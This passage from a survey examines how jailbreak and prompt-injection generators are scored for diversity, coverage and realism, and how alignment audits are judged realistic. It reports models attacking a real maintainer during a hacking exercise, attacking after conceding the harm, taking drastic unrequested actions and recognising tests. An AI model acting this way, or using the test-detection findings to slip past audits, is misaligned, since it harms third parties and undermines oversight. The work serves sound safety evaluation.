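A lower Self-BLEU score means more varied wording. *VERA-V* (Liao, Lochab and Zhang, 2026) reports a score of about 0.44 for a generator that attacks models through text and images together. It gives no rival's score for comparison, because most earlier methods of this kind don't produce many variants of an attack on one goal. A lone Self-BLEU score is hard to interpret, particularly because it tends to rise with the number of attacks, as each one has more texts to overlap with. The main weakness of Self-BLEU is that rewording lowers it, so a generator could improve its score by swapping in synonyms without finding any new failures.

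Embeddings are less sensitive to synonyms. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenRT*, a framework that runs 37 attack methods under common settings, measure diversity as the mean distance between all pairs of successful prompts:

Diversity = 2 / (n(n − 1)) × Σ (1 − cos(eᵢ, eⱼ)), summed over all pairs i < j,

where eᵢ is the embedding of prompt i. The cosine is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles, so identical prompts score 0. Surface changes can still inflate the score. Damianakis and Psounis cite a study in which generators learned to raise embedding and token distances by changing capital letters and adding irrelevant prefixes.

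An average over pairs also levels off quickly. Suppose a large set of attacks falls into k equally common kinds, with identical attacks within each kind and right angles between kinds. The mean distance is then about 1 − 1/k, which is 0.5 for two kinds, 0.9 for ten and 0.99 for a hundred. Going from ten kinds to a hundred barely moves the score. The Vendi score avoids this by turning the similarities into an effective number of distinct attacks. It is

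VS = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ),

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the table of pairwise similarities divided by the number of attacks. In the same example it equals k, so it would rise from 10 to 100. It grows with the size of the sample, though, so it can only compare sets of equal size.

Any embedding measure also depends on which differences the embedding picks up. If 200 attacks have 200 different goals, they will lie some distance apart even if the generator wrapped every goal in the same template. Damianakis and Psounis therefore replace the goal and the names in each injection with placeholders before embedding it. Beutel and colleagues report overall diversity and style diversity separately. In their tests of prompt injection, a simple prompted generator succeeded 2% of the time and one of their trained generators 32%. The trained generator's attacks were less varied in style (0.56, against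 0.78 for the prompted generator), but the overall diversity score hardly reflected this (0.21 against 0.23).

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) scores each new attack by how well a fixed dictionary of known strategies explains it, so a lower score means a more novel attack. When the researchers trained a generator without a diversity reward, the score rose over time from 0.797 to 0.860. With the reward, it fell from 0.777 to 0.659. The target that trained on the more varied attacks also became better at resisting an unfamiliar family of attacks. Its failure rate fell from 50% to 20%, though it had started out weaker and had more room to improve.

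### Why Rainbow Teaming scored near zero

When Wang and colleagues calculated their diversity score for attacks on GPT-5.2, EvoSynth scored highest, at 0.820. It also had the highest success rate, 99.0%, so it dominated every other method on these two measures. Mousetrap had nearly the same success rate, 97.5%, but a diversity of only 0.174. The three lowest-scoring methods, all below 0.001, included Rainbow Teaming, which is designed to produce varied attacks. Wang and colleagues describe all three as writing virtually identical prompts for different requests.

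Sample size may explain this. Rainbow Teaming's success rate against GPT-5.2 was 0.5%. All the success rates in the study are multiples of 0.5%, which fits a list of 200 requests, so 0.5% would be a single success. One prompt forms no pairs, so the formula divides zero by zero. If the software prints 0 when this happens, the score means there were no pairs to compare.

How OpenRT runs its attacks may also affect the score, because each method takes one harmful request and returns one result. Rainbow Teaming normally outputs a full archive, so any variety left in the archive would not count toward the score.

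JOOD and CS-DJ also scored near zero, but too few successes can't explain their scores. JOOD succeeded on 65.0% of requests and CS-DJ on 15.0%, or about 130 and 30 successes. Both attack through images. Liao and colleagues describe CS-DJ as splitting a request into pictures of text, surrounded by distracting images. If Wang and colleagues embedded only the accompanying text, which may hardly change between requests, the score would miss any variation in the images.

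Another result casts doubt on the sample-size explanation. HADES, also an image attack, had a success rate of 0.0% against GPT-5.2 but a diversity score of 0.604, which is impossible if the score covers only successful prompts from the same run. Either the two figures come from different runs or the diversity score includes some failed prompts. If it includes failed prompts, Rainbow Teaming's prompts may really have been almost identical. Reporting the number of prompts behind each score would have resolved most of this uncertainty.

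### Comparing equal numbers of successes

Raw category counts favour generators that succeed more often, because each success is another chance to reach a new category. Ecologists have the same problem when they compare the number of species in a large sample and a small one. They use rarefaction, which estimates how many species the large sample would have contained at the smaller sample's size.

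One generator can cover more categories than another in total but fewer at equal sample size. Suppose the first generator has 12 successes in five categories, with eight in one category and one in each of the other four. The second has four successes, each in a different category. The first therefore covers five categories and the second covers four. If four of the first generator's 12 successes are drawn at random, each of the four rare categories has a 4 in 12 chance of appearing, which adds 1.33 categories on average, and the common category is almost certain to appear. The first generator's expected total is then about 2.3 categories, compared with four for the second.

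In general, if a generator has n successes, of which n_c fall in category c, the expected number of categories among k random successes is

E(k) = Σ [1 − C(n − n_c, k) / C(n, k)],

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the chance that all k draws miss category c.

Topic counts also need to account for the number of successful attacks. When a generator finds fewer than 1,000 successes for a policy, Hu and colleagues use all of them, so a low diversity score can mean either that the attacks are repetitive or that there are few of them.

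The ranking can depend on the value of k. Damianakis and Psounis compared generators at equal sample sizes by averaging over random subsets, which amounts to rarefaction. With 98 successes each, AutoPI covered 22.9 techniques on average and PIMiner 20.4. With eight successes each, PIMiner led by 14.3 to 10.1, and AutoPI overtook it only at about 60 successes. A single injection from PIMiner usually combines several techniques, so a few injections cover many techniques, while AutoPI builds each injection around one sub-technique and needs more successes to cover as many. Plotting E(k) for every k shows such a crossing, which a comparison at a single sample size would miss.

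Comparing generators at equal sample size measures how varied their successes are and, by design, excludes how many each can find. A team with a fixed budget may care more about the total number of categories found, and the right measure for that is the raw count at equal cost. If one generator leads at equal cost and the other at equal sample size, the difference comes from how many successes each one finds.

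### When a generator and its score share a taxonomy

AutoPI asks a language model for one injection per sub-technique in the PIAtlas taxonomy, reworks those that fail, and is then scored for coverage on the same taxonomy. Damianakis and Psounis, who also created PIAtlas, recognise that a high score could reflect how they built the attacks. Comparisons on this score could therefore favour AutoPI over methods that don't use PIAtlas to generate attacks.

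The evaluation has several safeguards. Claude Opus 5.5 labelled the successful injections from every generator without being told which generator had written them or which technique was intended. It labelled each text in three separate calls, and a label counted if at least two calls agreed. Only 73% of the successes from AutoPI's sweep were labelled with the sub-technique that the model had been asked for, so the labels did not just repeat AutoPI's instructions. The rival generators also had more than an equal share of the computing power for the coverage test.

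Damianakis and Psounis then ran two checks for circularity. One compared coverage at equal sample size, and the other measured embedding distance, which doesn't involve the taxonomy. The results for AgentDojo with Qwen3.6-35B were:

| Generator | Techniques, all successes | Techniques, 98 successes | Mean distance | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPI | 31 | 22.9 | 0.47 | 9.7 |
| PIMiner | 22 | 20.4 | 0.45 | 9.7 |
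| AutoDojo | 21 | 18.9 | 0.26 | 3.4 |
| Climbing the Hill | 21 | 16.5 | 0.32 | 5.9 |

The equal-sample check corrects for the number of successes, but it still counts PIAtlas techniques, so it can't rule out circularity. Only the embedding check can, and on that check AutoPI's lead over PIMiner mostly disappears. These figures come from the same encoder that Damianakis and Psounis used in their work on the taxonomy. With a different encoder, PIMiner came first, at 0.53 and 13.9, while AutoPI scored at most 0.50 and 11.8. AutoPI did better on scenarios that the benchmark's standard injection fails to break, where it led on both measures with both encoders.

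The evidence that AutoPI is more varied than AutoDojo and Climbing the Hill is fairly strong, but its lead over PIMiner depends on the taxonomy, the encoder and the choice of scenarios. A better test would score all four generators on an independently written taxonomy that none of them had used. Damianakis and Psounis have run AutoPI only with their own taxonomy.

The provider's safety filter blocked some of the labelling calls, which removed 10% of PIMiner's successes and 5% of Climbing the Hill's from the count, so some of their techniques may be missing. AutoPI's techniques may be undercounted too, because it stops at its first success on each scenario, which gives techniques late in its sweep fewer chances.

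On a more robust target, the counts are very small. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, AutoPI covered five classes and its rivals covered four, two and one, so its coverage was between 25% and 400% higher. Each generator had only four to six successes, so one more success could have changed the order.

The version of AutoPI in the table, which sweeps through the taxonomy, also gives up some success for coverage. It broke 42.9% of scenarios and covered 31 techniques. With the same 529 attempts per scenario, a version that only reworks the benchmark's standard injection broke 67.0% of scenarios but covered 20 techniques.

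### False successes that look like discoveries

If a generator makes 1,000 attempts and all of them fail, but the judge wrongly marks 2% of them as successes, the run records 20 false successes. If these fall at random across 14 categories, they cover 14 × (1 − (13/14)²⁰), or about 11, of the categories on average. The generator would then appear to cover more categories than generator A in the invented table, even though it never succeeded.

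The effect is worse on a longer list. The same 20 mistakes, spread over the 108 cells of AutoRedClaw's grid, would fill about 18 cells, so nearly every mistake would count as a new discovery. Rarefaction doesn't help here, because at a sample size of 20 the generator that never works would still look more varied than one whose 20 real successes came from three categories.

Hu and colleagues' 10% threshold prevents most of this, because a 2% error rate isn't enough on its own to make a category count as covered. It can still push a category past the threshold, since a true success rate of 9% becomes 10.8% if the judge labels every real success correctly and 2% of failures as successes. On AgentDojo, a program checks whether the agent carried out the injected instruction, so false successes should be less of a problem there than with a judge that reads responses. AutoPI's counts are more sensitive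 to labelling errors, because one wrong label on a real success can add a technique. For Claude Haiku 5.5, where there were so few successes, Damianakis and Psounis accepted a label only if all three calls agreed.

Measuring coverage takes much less checking by hand than confirming every success. If one confirmed success covers a category, people only need to read successes in each category until they find a real one. Categories with just one or two successes need the most careful checking, because a mistake there can change the number of categories covered.

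### Estimating what a generator has not found

A run always ends with some failures undiscovered. Ecologists also have estimators for how many categories remain unseen, based on the number seen only once or twice. If many categories have appeared exactly once, there are probably others that have not appeared yet.

Suppose 100 successes fall into 12 categories, of which five have one success and two have two. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next success belongs to a new category is f₁/n, where f₁ is the number of categories seen once. Here it is 5/100, or 5%. Chao1 estimates the total number of categories that the generator can reach, including those not yet seen:

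Chao1 = S + f₁² / (2f₂) = 12 + 25/4 ≈ 18,

where S is the number seen so far and f₂ the number seen twice. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) gives another estimate of the total, Sn/(n − f₁), which comes to 12.6 for the same data. It works best when all categories are about equally common, whereas Chao1 is meant as a lower bound whatever their frequencies.

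*Rarity of Singletons Matters* (2026) found that Chao1-type estimators overshot the number of new categories in a further batch of answers from a language model, because they estimate all the categories still unseen, not just those the next batch would reveal. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) uses a smoothed version of Good–Turing to predict how many new items a given number of further queries would produce.

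All these estimates are very sensitive to the judge's errors, because attacks wrongly marked as successful tend to fall in categories with no other successes. If three of the five categories seen once in the example were mistakes, the Good–Turing estimate would fall from 5% to about 2% and the Chao1 estimate from 18 to 10.

Even with perfect labels, the estimators assume that successes are independent draws from a fixed distribution. A generator that learns during the run breaks this assumption. If it keeps refining one attack that works, its successes pile up in a few categories, hardly any category appears only once, and the Good–Turing estimate falls towards zero while whole areas remain untested. When the generator later finds a new approach, many new categories can appear at once. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018), which treats software testing as a search for species, describes such surges in testing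 tools that learn from feedback and calls the problem adaptive bias.

Other designs raise the estimate. An archive keeps one attack per cell, so every filled cell counts as seen exactly once, and the Good–Turing estimate of the chance of a new discovery is 100% even when the grid is full. Removing near-duplicates or telling the generator to avoid earlier topics also distorts the counts, because the estimators need repeats. The basic formulas allow only one category per success, so they don't fit injections that combine several techniques.

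In *An Upper Bound on the Probability*, Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026) apply f₁/n to reports from people testing software before release, as a cautious estimate of the chance that a user meets an undiscovered defect. They point out that with an automated testing tool, a defect's frequency reflects how the tool samples and doesn't measure how often users would meet it. The same is true of red-team generators. The estimate is also cautious only on average. In their simulation with 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, it averaged 0.293 against a true value of 0.277, but it was too low in 47% of samples.

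Developers also tend to check the estimate repeatedly and stop testing once it looks low enough, which makes them more likely to stop when it is low by chance. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, construct an upper bound that, with a chosen probability, holds after every test simultaneously, so developers can check it after each one. The basic version assumes that inputs are drawn independently from the distribution the system will meet in use. They extend it to adaptive choice of tasks and to imperfect automated judges, but the adaptive version only covers known differences between the test inputs and real use, and the difference is unknown for a red-team generator's prompts.

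The basic estimators can still work if the generator stops learning before the count begins. Liao and colleagues trained their generator for five steps, froze it and drew 100 attacks for each goal. The simplest version of Jailbreak-Zero never learns during a run. Successes from a fixed generator like these are close to independent draws if the researcher keeps duplicates. The estimate then describes what that generator would find if it continued, and a different generator might reach categories that the first never would.

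## Measuring realism

Researchers use "realism" for three different properties of an attack. It can mean that the attack is fluent text instead of gibberish, that it resembles what real users send, or that the target can't distinguish the test from ordinary use. A request set in an elaborate fictional emergency can be fluent, but few users would send one, and the target may well identify it as a test.

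Different uses of red teaming need different properties. Fluency matters if the system under test screens out garbled input, or if the team wants to find failures that ordinary users might run into. A team that expects determined attackers can often do without it, since attackers can send gibberish. Resemblance to user messages matters for estimating how often a live product would break its policies. Tests that the target can't recognise matter most when the team is studying what a model does without being asked to misbehave, such as whether a coding agent cheats when it can't finish a task. If the model behaves differently when a situation looks like a test, the results may not carry over to deployment.

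### Perplexity and the fidelity ratio

The usual measure of fluency is perplexity, which is how badly a language model predicts a text. The model gives each token (a word or part of a word) a probability based on the tokens before it. For a text of N tokens,

PPL = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln π(xₖ | x₁, …, xₖ₋₁)),

where π is the model's probability for the token that actually came next. If every token had a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20, as if the model had been choosing among 20 equally likely tokens at each step. Random strings score far higher than ordinary prose.

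Wang and colleagues' formal definition of an attack includes an upper limit on the prompt's perplexity to ensure what they call stealthiness. This limit removes gibberish, but any grammatical prompt can pass, however odd the request.

Hu and colleagues go a step further and compare attacks with real user prompts. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users chose to share. The tuned model then scores both the real prompts and the generated ones. With P policies,

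Fidelity = (1/P) × Σ PPL(real) / PPL(p),

where PPL(p) is the perplexity of the prompts generated for policy p. Suppose real prompts have a perplexity of 20, and a generator's prompts have 25 on one policy and 50 on another. The two ratios are 0.8 and 0.4, so the fidelity is 0.6.

Hu and colleagues trained several configurations of their generator, including one for diversity, one for fidelity and one for both. The last column is 1 divided by the fidelity score, which is roughly the ratio of the attacks' perplexity to that of real prompts.

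| Configuration | Diversity | Fidelity | Perplexity relative to real prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 321.0 | 0.506 | 2.0 |
| Diversity specialist | 346.4 | 0.436 | 2.3 |
| Fidelity specialist | 169.2 | 0.553 | 1.8 |

### Faults of the ratio

The score depends on the model that computes it. Suppose one scoring model gives real prompts a perplexity of 20, generator A's prompts 40 and generator B's 50. A then scores 0.5 and B scores 0.4. A second scoring model might give perplexities of 12, 30 and 20 for the same three sets of prompts, in which case A would score 0.4 and B 0.6. Neither model is wrong, because they have learned to predict different things.

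The choice of real prompts also matters, mainly through its effect on the tuning. The perplexity of real prompts is the same for every generator, so it scales all the scores equally and can't change their order. But the scores could all be too low if Hu and colleagues measured this perplexity on the prompts they used for tuning, because the model had already been tuned on those prompts and would predict them unusually well.

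A more serious problem is that most people who shared their ChatGPT conversations were not asking for anything harmful, so a genuine harmful request may score poorly because of its subject. A fairer reference point than 1 would be the score real harmful requests get under the same model.

The score also covers only English, because Hu and colleagues used an English-only version of ShareGPT, although their coverage measure allows for eight languages. They expect the method to work in other languages, but each would need its own collection of user prompts, and scores from different models and collections would not be comparable.

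Rewarding low perplexity also favours bland text, whereas real messages contain names, typing errors and odd details that are hard to predict. If real prompts have a perplexity of 20, a generator that wrote only stock phrases could have a perplexity of 10, for a fidelity of 2. A ratio above 1 means the attacks are more predictable than user messages, so higher scores beyond that point indicate less resemblance. An alternative is the distance |ln(PPL(real) / PPL(p))|, which is 0 when the two perplexities match and grows as they differ in either direction. Even a perfect match is weak evidence of realism, since a mixture of stock phrases and gibberish could have the same average perplexity as real prompts.

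No published configuration comes near 1, but training can bring a generator closer. Hu and colleagues used the same tuned GPT-2 to choose the training examples for fidelity and to measure the result. Adding these examples raised fidelity from 0.433 to 0.553, while the average success rate fell from 56.2% to 50.9% and diversity from 181.9 to 169.2. The attacks became easier for that GPT-2 to predict, but it is less clear whether they became more like user messages. Scoring them with a model that had no part in the training would be a better test.

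They also tried steering an untrained generator's word choices towards those of a model of user prompts. At the stronger of two settings, this raised fidelity only from 0.475 to 0.498 and cut the success rate from 21.1% to 12.6%.

### Tests that the target can recognise

Tests of AI agents often take place in a simulated world. In Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, one model (the auditor) plays the user and invents the results of the target's actions, such as the contents of a file the target opens. The auditor is therefore the generator, and a mistake in its invented world can reveal to the target that it is being tested. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added measures against this.

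One way to measure whether the target recognises a test is to count how often it mentions in its reasoning that it may be in one. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a lower bound, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Asking a model to tell tests from real use probably gives something closer to an upper bound, because it may spot a test when asked even if it didn't think about the possibility during the task.

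Asking a model to rate realism doesn't work well. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated transcripts from 0 to 10. Its ratings clustered at a few values, and it sometimes confidently labelled real coding sessions as tests.

They prefer the realism win rate, which builds on earlier work. A judge sees an audit transcript next to a real one and has to say which is real. Over N real transcripts,

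Win rate = (number of pairs in which the judge picks the audit) / N.

A judge that can't tell an audit from a real session picks the audit half the time, so the natural goal is a win rate of 50%. Kissane and colleagues ran 50 audits in which the target was told to make code pass an impossible test without changing the test. They compared each audit with 25 of Kissane's own coding sessions. Ordinary audits had an average win rate of 4.6%. When the auditor could copy from real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases, the rate rose to 32.8%. The share of audits in which the target cheated did not change significantly, though they warn that other models or more convincing tests might give a different result.

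Adding real materials doesn't help if the scenario itself is implausible. In an audit where the target learned that it was about to be shut down and could prevent the shutdown, the win rate stayed near zero even with the real materials. Rewriting the scenario in more detail raised the win rate to 15.0%, and adding the materials as well raised it only to 19.3%.

The judge's idea of what is normal also affects the score. Kissane and colleagues compared real transcripts with one another and found that Sonnet 4.5 tended to mistake real users' conversations for tests when they contained harmful requests. ShareGPT creates the same difficulty for fidelity. If all the real transcripts are harmless, a judge can identify the test correctly just by choosing the more harmful transcript. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) therefore includes 10 sessions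 with misbehaviour among its 30 real ones. Its audits also start from real sessions, so the researchers can compare each audit's win rate with that of the session it continues. A real session may score low because its subject looks suspicious, but if the continuation scores even lower, the simulation is probably the cause.

### The cost of a more convincing test

Ahlqvist and colleagues tried to make audits more realistic by spending more computation on them. The auditor drafts several versions of each step, a copy of the target criticises them, and another copy picks the one that looks most like real use. The target also serves as the judge for the win rate. Over about 150 scenarios, the results were:

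| Target and judge | Ordinary audits | Refined audits |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

All four rates rose, but even the refined audits' rates were far from 50%. Each row has its own judge, so Opus 4.8's lower rates may mean that it is better at spotting tests, not that its audits were less realistic. The gains may also be somewhat overstated, because the same model helped write the audits and then judged them, much as GPT-2 did for Hu and colleagues.

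The refined audits drifted from what they were supposed to test. The drift was worst with GPT-5.5, whose criticisms kept to the audit's purpose only 9% of the time, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8. Win rates still rose among the scenarios that still tested what they were supposed to, so drift doesn't explain the whole improvement.

There was also a trade-off between realism and finding failures. For a similar cost, the auditor could make many more attempts at each scenario instead of refining every step. On Sonnet 4.6, the most realistic of these attempts reached a win rate of 18%, compared with 28% for refined audits on the same scenarios. However, the most alarming attempts showed worse behaviour than the refined audits. More attempts would therefore suit a team looking for as many failures as possible, but a team worried that the target is behaving well because it suspects a test would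 do better with refinement.

Refinement changed which failures appeared as well as how many. Judges' scores for worrying behaviour rose for the two Claude models and Gemini but fell for GPT-5.5. In ordinary audits, GPT-5.5 had often taken drastic, unrequested steps, such as emailing a regulator. The refined audits rarely set up the blunt confrontations that led to this. They contained more harmful requests hidden in routine work, which Sonnet 4.6 was more likely to go along with. The two sets of audits were therefore testing somewhat different things, which a single realism score doesn't show.

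### When the target wrongly thinks it is in a simulation

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. The model had internet access and tried to plant malicious code in a real software project, using fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. The model had described the people it targeted as "personas" in the exercise.

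Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident without internet access. They took the summary Mythos 5 was using to track its work and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. After about four additions, the model usually acknowledged, when asked directly, that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. It still attacked in every run with all 16. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" reduced this to 3 attacks in 25 runs.

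The incident shows that a target's belief that it is in a simulation is poor evidence of an unrealistic test. Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained an instruction file for AI coding assistants, though many human programmers also use such files. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and so supported carrying on.

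They then built 100 simulated scenarios and ran eight models through them. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. The rates for the other six ranged from 8% for Opus 4.8 to zero for Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5. The researchers also searched the models' reasoning for two kinds of suspicion that could bias these rates in opposite directions.

A model that believes its surroundings are fake might attack because nobody can get hurt, and the test would then overstate the danger. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra stated that the results of its actions were fabricated. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24%, and the other models in fewer than 10%. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) had reported that Astra attacked more often than earlier OpenAI models. Some of that increase could come from Astra recognizing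 the simulation, although its attacks still broke the rules of the exercise.

A model may instead suspect that someone is testing its alignment, meaning whether it respects the limits it has been given. It might then behave better than it otherwise would, and the test would understate the danger. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs, but when the researchers asked it afterwards what the test was for, it identified an alignment test 45% of the time. Anthropic's later models attacked much less and suspected an alignment test much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better behaviour and how much from better recognition of tests.

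Recognising a test matters only as far as it changes behaviour, and that change is harder to measure. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema discusses Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states examined each audit, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that awareness of the test was linked to something the model chose to do. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of audits, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema points out that these figures don't measure whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Running matched scenarios with and without the signs of a test would come closer to measuring this.

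### Human raters and discriminators

Human raters can do the same task as the judge in a win-rate test, picking the real message from a pair of one real and one generated. People who handle a product's real traffic are sensible raters of resemblance to user messages. At least two should rate each pair, because if they often disagree with each other, an automated judge's agreement with either of them means little.

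Human labels also help in choosing a judge. Ahlqvist and colleagues labelled 65 audits flagged because the target seemed to suspect a test. A judge that scored one property at a time matched their labels better than one that scored every property in a single pass. These labels concern what the target said, so they don't show how well people can spot an audit. People are also an imperfect substitute for the target, which may recognise a test from details they miss.

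A discriminator, a classifier trained to separate real prompts from generated ones, avoids some of the faults of perplexity. It can learn that bland text is a giveaway, for instance. If half the prompts are real, the best possible discriminator has an accuracy of

1/2 + d/2,

where d is the total variation distance between the two kinds of prompt. It is 0 if they have identical distributions and 1 if they don't overlap at all. No discriminator can beat this on average, so an accuracy of 80% on new prompts is evidence that d is at least about 0.6. An accuracy of 50% is much less informative, because the discriminator may simply be weak. Kissane and colleagues likewise found that judges differed dramatically in how well they detected audits, so a high win rate is only impressive against a judge that can catch other audits.

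### What kind of scale the scores form

On an ordinal scale, only the order of the scores has meaning, as with places in a race. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal differences between scores also represent equal differences in the quantity measured. A ratio scale, such as length, also has a true zero, so one value can be twice another.

Fidelity is a ratio scale for perplexity, since halving the score on a policy means doubling the perplexity, but there is no evidence that equal steps in fidelity are equal steps in realism. Suppose one change to a generator raises its fidelity from 0.2 to 0.4, and another raises it from 0.4 to 0.7. The second gain is larger in the score itself (0.3 against 0.2), but the first is larger on a logarithmic scale (0.69 against 0.56), which is just as natural for perplexity.

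Even the order of two generators can depend on how their scores are averaged over policies. If generator A scores 0.9 and 0.2 on two policies and generator B scores 0.5 on both, A has the higher arithmetic mean, 0.55 to 0.50. B has the higher geometric mean, which is equivalent to averaging the logarithms, by 0.50 to 0.42. Fidelity scores are therefore best used only to rank generators, and only when the scores are below 1 and come from the same scoring model, reference prompts and averaging rule.

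The win rate for Sonnet 4.6 rose from 10% to 26%, which means the audit fooled the judge in 16 more pairs out of every 100. The rate for GPT-5.5 rose from 1% to 6%, but the smaller increase doesn't show that realism improved less, because the odds of fooling the judge rose about sixfold for GPT-5.5 and threefold for Sonnet 4.6. With the same judge and the same set of real transcripts, a higher win rate up to 50% is a reasonable sign of a more realistic test, but the size of the difference between two rates has no fixed meaning in terms of realism. Above 50%, the judge finds the audits more convincing than real use, so the two still differ.

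Ratings from 1 to 10 are ordinal at best. Ahlqvist and colleagues rescale their judges' scores for voiced suspicion to between 0 and 1 and average them, which assumes that the step from 2 to 3 is the same size as the step from 8 to 9. When ratings cluster at the two ends, as Kissane and colleagues found, the average may fall near the middle, where hardly any transcripts score. The share of transcripts above a stated cutoff is easier to interpret than the average.

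Pareto dominance depends only on the order of the scores. Neither the balanced configuration nor either of the two specialists dominates another, because their order by fidelity is the reverse of their order by diversity. Replacing the fidelity ratio with its logarithm doesn't change this, but it can reverse a ranking by hypervolume, which depends on the sizes of the gaps between scores.

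## What is compared: a single result, a range of settings or a set of attacks

The balanced configuration and the two specialists are three settings of the same generator, Jailbreak-Zero. A comparison with another method can use one setting, all three, or individual attacks instead of settings. This choice determines which objectives make sense and what a method must achieve to count as better.

### One point for each generator

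Most comparisons reduce a generator to one point, its average scores at a single setting. In *Jailbreak-R1*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured the success rate and diversity of nine methods, each on up to eight targets. On GPT-4o, their method, also called Jailbreak-R1, scored 62.0% for success and 0.987 for diversity. An earlier method, AutoDAN-Turbo, scored 49.0% and 0.901, so Jailbreak-R1 dominates it on that target.

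A single result shows how the generator performs at only one setting. A method with a low diversity score may have been run at a setting that favours attack success over diversity.

### One point for each setting

Hu and colleagues published four scores for each of eight settings. Gemma 3, an open model from Google, wrote 20,000 attack prompts per policy, twice the budget in their definition of coverage. Llama 3.1 8B was the target, and Llama Guard 3 was the judge.

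| Setting | Coverage | Average success | Diversity | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 64.3% | 21.1% | 196.1 | 0.475 |
| Untrained, adjusted | 50.0% | 15.2% | 215.5 | 0.480 |
| Balanced | 85.9% | 48.4% | 321.0 | 0.506 |
| Success only | 92.9% | 56.2% | 181.9 | 0.433 |
| Mild diversity | 92.9% | 54.9% | 216.1 | 0.441 |
| Diversity specialist | 85.9% | 52.5% | 346.4 | 0.436 |
| Mild fidelity | 85.9% | 53.5% | 173.6 | 0.520 |
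| Fidelity specialist | 85.9% | 50.9% | 169.2 | 0.553 |

The 85.9% is probably a slip, since 12 of 14 policies is 85.7%.

Hu and colleagues produced the adjusted version by asking the untrained generator for new topics and steering its wording towards that of real users. They trained the other six versions on the generator's earlier successes. The success-only version learned from a uniform sample of those successes. For the diversity settings they removed near-duplicates from the sample, for the fidelity settings they added examples chosen for low perplexity, and for the balanced setting they did both. When they trained the generator on only nine of the policies, its success rate also rose two- to fourfold on policies it had not trained on.

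Averaging the settings into one point would be a mistake, because users choose a setting and never get the average. The six trained settings have a mean diversity of 234.7 and a mean fidelity of 0.48, and the balanced setting beats both. On these two scores, a generator with only the balanced setting would therefore dominate the average of a generator that had the same setting and five others. Li, Chen and Yao (2020) warn in *How to Evaluate Solutions in Pareto-based Search-Based Software Engineering?* that comparing the best, mean or median value on each objective can favour a set of results that no decision maker would ever prefer.

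A generator can also produce several points without changing its settings. *Fair ASR* (2026) records how many calls a method needs, both to the target and to the attacker's own model, to reach a given success rate. Each success rate gives a separate point, and fewer calls are better. With Llama 3.1 8B as the target, six of the methods that use a language model to write attacks reached 60% within 100 target calls, and three reached 90%. ReNeLLM generally needed fewer target calls than PAIR or Rainbow Teaming but many more calls to its own model. No method needed the fewest calls of both kinds at every success rate.

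A red team can split its budget between two settings and pool the attacks, whereas most users of optimisation have to pick one option, as an engineer does when choosing a bridge design. The pooled attacks might cover more topics than either setting would alone. How many more can't be worked out from the table, because it lists only the number of topics for each setting and not which topics the settings share.

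### A set of attacks with their own scores

Hu and colleagues also score each prompt from 0 to 5, with one point for each unsafe answer out of five. Each prompt has its own perplexity too, so each attack could be a point on a chart of success against fluency.

The other two axes, diversity and coverage, don't apply to a single attack. One prompt can't be diverse, and counting the one policy it violates doesn't usefully measure coverage. An attack could be scored by its distance from the nearest other attack, but that score depends on the rest of the collection. Adding a near-copy of the attack would lower the score without changing the attack.

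Dominance also works badly on individual attacks. Zitzler and colleagues define an approximation set as a set in which no result is at least as good as another on every objective, and they discard dominated results as of no interest. This is reasonable for settings, because nobody needs a setting that is worse in every respect. But suppose a fraud prompt with a perplexity of 40 and a weapons prompt with a perplexity of 45 each draw five unsafe answers. The fraud prompt dominates the weapons prompt because its perplexity is lower, yet the developer still has to fix both failures.

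A developer who kept only undominated attacks would discard nearly all of the 20,000 prompts. Among prompts with the same number of unsafe answers, only the one with the lowest perplexity could remain. There are six possible success scores, so at most six prompts would remain, apart from exact ties, and one of them could be a prompt that never worked. It makes more sense to score the attacks as a collection, including their coverage and diversity, and to compare the whole collection as one point.

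### Two meanings of diversity

In optimisation papers, "diversity" usually describes the points on the chart. Li and colleagues list four qualities of a set of results: how close it comes to the best possible trade-offs, how large a region it covers, how evenly the results are distributed, and how many there are. The second and third make up this kind of diversity, and calling them "spread" avoids confusion with the diversity of attacks.

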